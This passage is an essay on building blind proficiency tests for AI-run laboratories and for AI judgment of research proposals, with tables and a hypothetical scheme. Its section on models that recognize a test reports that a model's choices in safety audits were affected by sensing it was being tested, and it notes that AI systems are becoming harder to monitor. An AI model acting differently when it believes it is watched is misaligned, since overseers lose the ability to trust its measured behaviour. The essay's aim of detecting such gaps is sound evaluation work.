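The third proposal is the roadmap for autonomous laboratories by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, published in July 2026. Its goals for the first year include building checks into every stage of an experiment and creating a shared benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency. The roadmap separates verification, which means checking whether the work was carried out correctly, from validation, which means checking whether the result matches physical reality. It also recommends that before an AI takes an action with serious consequences, people check the AI's understanding of the situation against measurements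 it doesn't control.

These goals are not yet a testing scheme, but they could lead to one. The US National Science Foundation has a program to link remotely operated laboratories through shared networks and data standards. Laboratories that already share standards could exchange test samples fairly easily.

### Which steps could a scheme test?

Whether a scheme is possible depends on the step of research. The table divides the work into four.

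| Step | Typical question | Could a scheme test it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What is in this powder? | Yes, if someone can supply samples of known composition |
| Analysis | Which compounds would produce this pattern? | Yes, with data from known samples or simulations |
| Inference | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Partly, with cases that contain a planted flaw |
| Choice of claim | What is worth studying or asserting? | Hardly, because organizers have only expert opinion or later events to go by |

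Organizers have already tested the first two steps using mixtures of known proteins and well-studied genomes. An AI system could take the same tests as human laboratories.

To test inference, an organizer could simulate patients in whom a disease raises the level of a protein, then see whether the AI wrongly concludes that the protein causes the disease. The organizer knows the right answer because they wrote the simulation. But this only tests for mistakes that the organizer thought of, and simulated data may be much tidier than data from real patients.

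Mathematical proofs don't need this kind of testing if the AI writes them in a language such as Lean. Software checks every step, so nobody has to judge a proof by the AI's past record. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think machine checking is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have so far come from mathematics and computing.

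Choosing what to study is among the hardest parts of research to grade. Some AI safety work is easy to grade and some is hard. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so the researchers could score each method. No such benchmark exists for deciding which of two research proposals is better.

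In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build a set of reference answers from expert opinion. AI safety researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, and the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the ranking in these pairs 77 percent of the time.

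The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would score about 50. The margin of error was about 10 points, so even this model may have done no better than chance. Its agreement rose to 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

The experts are also a weak standard. If two researchers make independent mistakes, 77 percent agreement implies that each picks the better proposal about 87 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with each researcher only about 87 percent of the time. If the researchers share a prejudice, they could be wrong more often than the implied 13 percent. The filtering removed the closest comparisons, much as the genome references left out the hardest regions. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were better. In an earlier experiment that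 Ding and colleagues describe, judges rated some AI ideas as highly novel, but the ideas did not hold up when people carried them out.

Another test is to compare an AI system's research proposals with papers published later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that scientists published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely the same concrete approaches. This scoring doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, but it rewards a model for matching what scientists did, even if they should have done something else, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly. In a blinded review, however, experts gave their worst ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so the scoring probably didn't miss many excellent ones.

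### Models that recognize a test

Human laboratories often do better when they know that a sample is a test, and an AI system might too. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. Investigators examined the model's internal workings during automated safety audits and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 percent. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction, and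 cheema argues that the company should measure both.

Those audits put models in situations designed to reveal misconduct, and models may recognize such situations more easily than a scientific test. An X-ray pattern from a test powder looks like any other, so a model would probably find it harder to identify as a test. A written case with a neat planted error might be easier to identify.

It's also easier to measure the effect in an AI than in a person. An organizer can give the model the same case many times, in fresh sessions so that it doesn't remember the earlier ones. The organizer can mention a test in half of the sessions and make the rest look like ordinary work. If the model makes more errors in the sessions that look ordinary, the difference shows roughly how much an open test overstates the model's accuracy. This estimate would be too low if the model also suspected a test in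 the ordinary-looking sessions.

A model's training data may also contain the answers, as happened with A-Lab's software and one of its targets. Disguising the test doesn't help then, and the organizer needs samples that nobody has published.

### Many laboratories, one model

Most AI agents now in use depend on a few commercial models, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. If 20 laboratories use the same model to interpret X-ray patterns, and it mistakes a disordered oxide for a new compound, all 20 will probably report the same wrong answer. A scheme that takes its assigned values from the majority will then hide the error, as the average of a biased peer group does. Checking the work with another company's model may help less than it seems to, because the two models may have been trained on much the same texts.

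The same problem affects the choice of research topics. Ding and colleagues warn that a thousand ideas from a model may turn out to follow only a handful of patterns when someone looks at them together, even though each may look new compared with the existing literature.

Shared errors do have one advantage for a testing scheme, because a test of one copy also provides evidence about the others. If 20 laboratories share a model and each receives 15 different cases a year, the model gets as much testing in one year as a clinical laboratory gets in 20 years. If it makes no mistakes on those 300 cases, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1 percent.

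This wouldn't work if all 20 laboratories received the same 15 cases, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. Unlike a clinical scheme, a scheme for AI should therefore mostly send different samples to laboratories that share a model. Sending every laboratory a few of the same samples would still help find local faults, such as a badly aligned X-ray machine.

### An illustrative scheme

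The following scheme is hypothetical, and its numbers are only meant to be plausible. It is for laboratories like A-Lab, where AI and robots make inorganic compounds and identify them with X-rays.

| Part of the scheme | What happens every three months |
|---|---|
| Powders | The organizer sends two pure compounds, two weighed mixtures and two known disordered compounds that resemble ordered predictions |
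| Data files | The AI interprets 20 X-ray patterns from well-studied materials, five of them disordered |
| Written reports | The AI evaluates five sound reports and five that each contain one planted error |
| Audit | An outside laboratory picks one claimed new compound at random and examines it by a different method |

Laboratories would also take an extra round of data files and reports whenever they changed the model or the analysis software. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want laboratories to track versions of their models as carefully as they track their instruments, because an unannounced update could change the results. A new batch of reagent could similarly change a clinical laboratory's results.

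To keep the test blind, one member of staff would put the powders into the robots' ordinary queue under ordinary labels, and the data files would arrive among the day's real ones. The person who loads the powders would not know what they contain. A quarter of the test files would be openly marked as tests so that the organizer could compare them with the unmarked ones.

The organizer would fix the scoring before each round. For a mixture, the AI would have to name the right compounds and give their amounts to within 5 percentage points. Calling a known material new would be a serious failure, and a single case would lead to an investigation. "Cannot tell" would be the right answer only where the organizer had established that the X-ray pattern wasn't enough to determine the answer. Otherwise a cautious system could pass by answering "cannot tell" every time. The organizer would score measurement,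 analysis and judgment separately, so that a laboratory would know what to fix.

If the software misclassified half of all disordered materials as new ones, it would have only a 1 in 256 chance of getting the year's eight disordered powders right. If it misclassified one in ten, it would have a 43 percent chance of classifying all eight correctly. Adding the 20 disordered patterns in the data files would reduce that to about 5 percent.

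Failure would matter only if someone outside the laboratory acted on the scores. A journal or materials database could refuse automated identifications from laboratories that had not passed. After a failure, a chemist would have to identify every product by hand until the laboratory passed two rounds in a row. The laboratory would also have to recheck everything it had claimed since its last pass.

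The most serious objection is that the regular rounds use only known materials, while these laboratories are meant to make new ones. A model has probably read about many known compounds in training and may identify them partly from memory, which wouldn't help it with a new one. Its scores could make it look more reliable than it is on the claims that matter most. The audits do examine those claims, but there are only four a year. A laboratory that was wrong about one new compound in five would still have a 41 percent chance of passing all four.

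The organizer could reduce the problem by using compounds that chemists had just identified but not yet published, as the protein-folding contest does with new structures. But because chemists would have to make and identify the compounds first, the test would be biased toward materials that people can already identify with confidence. An AI that did well on it might still fail on the others.
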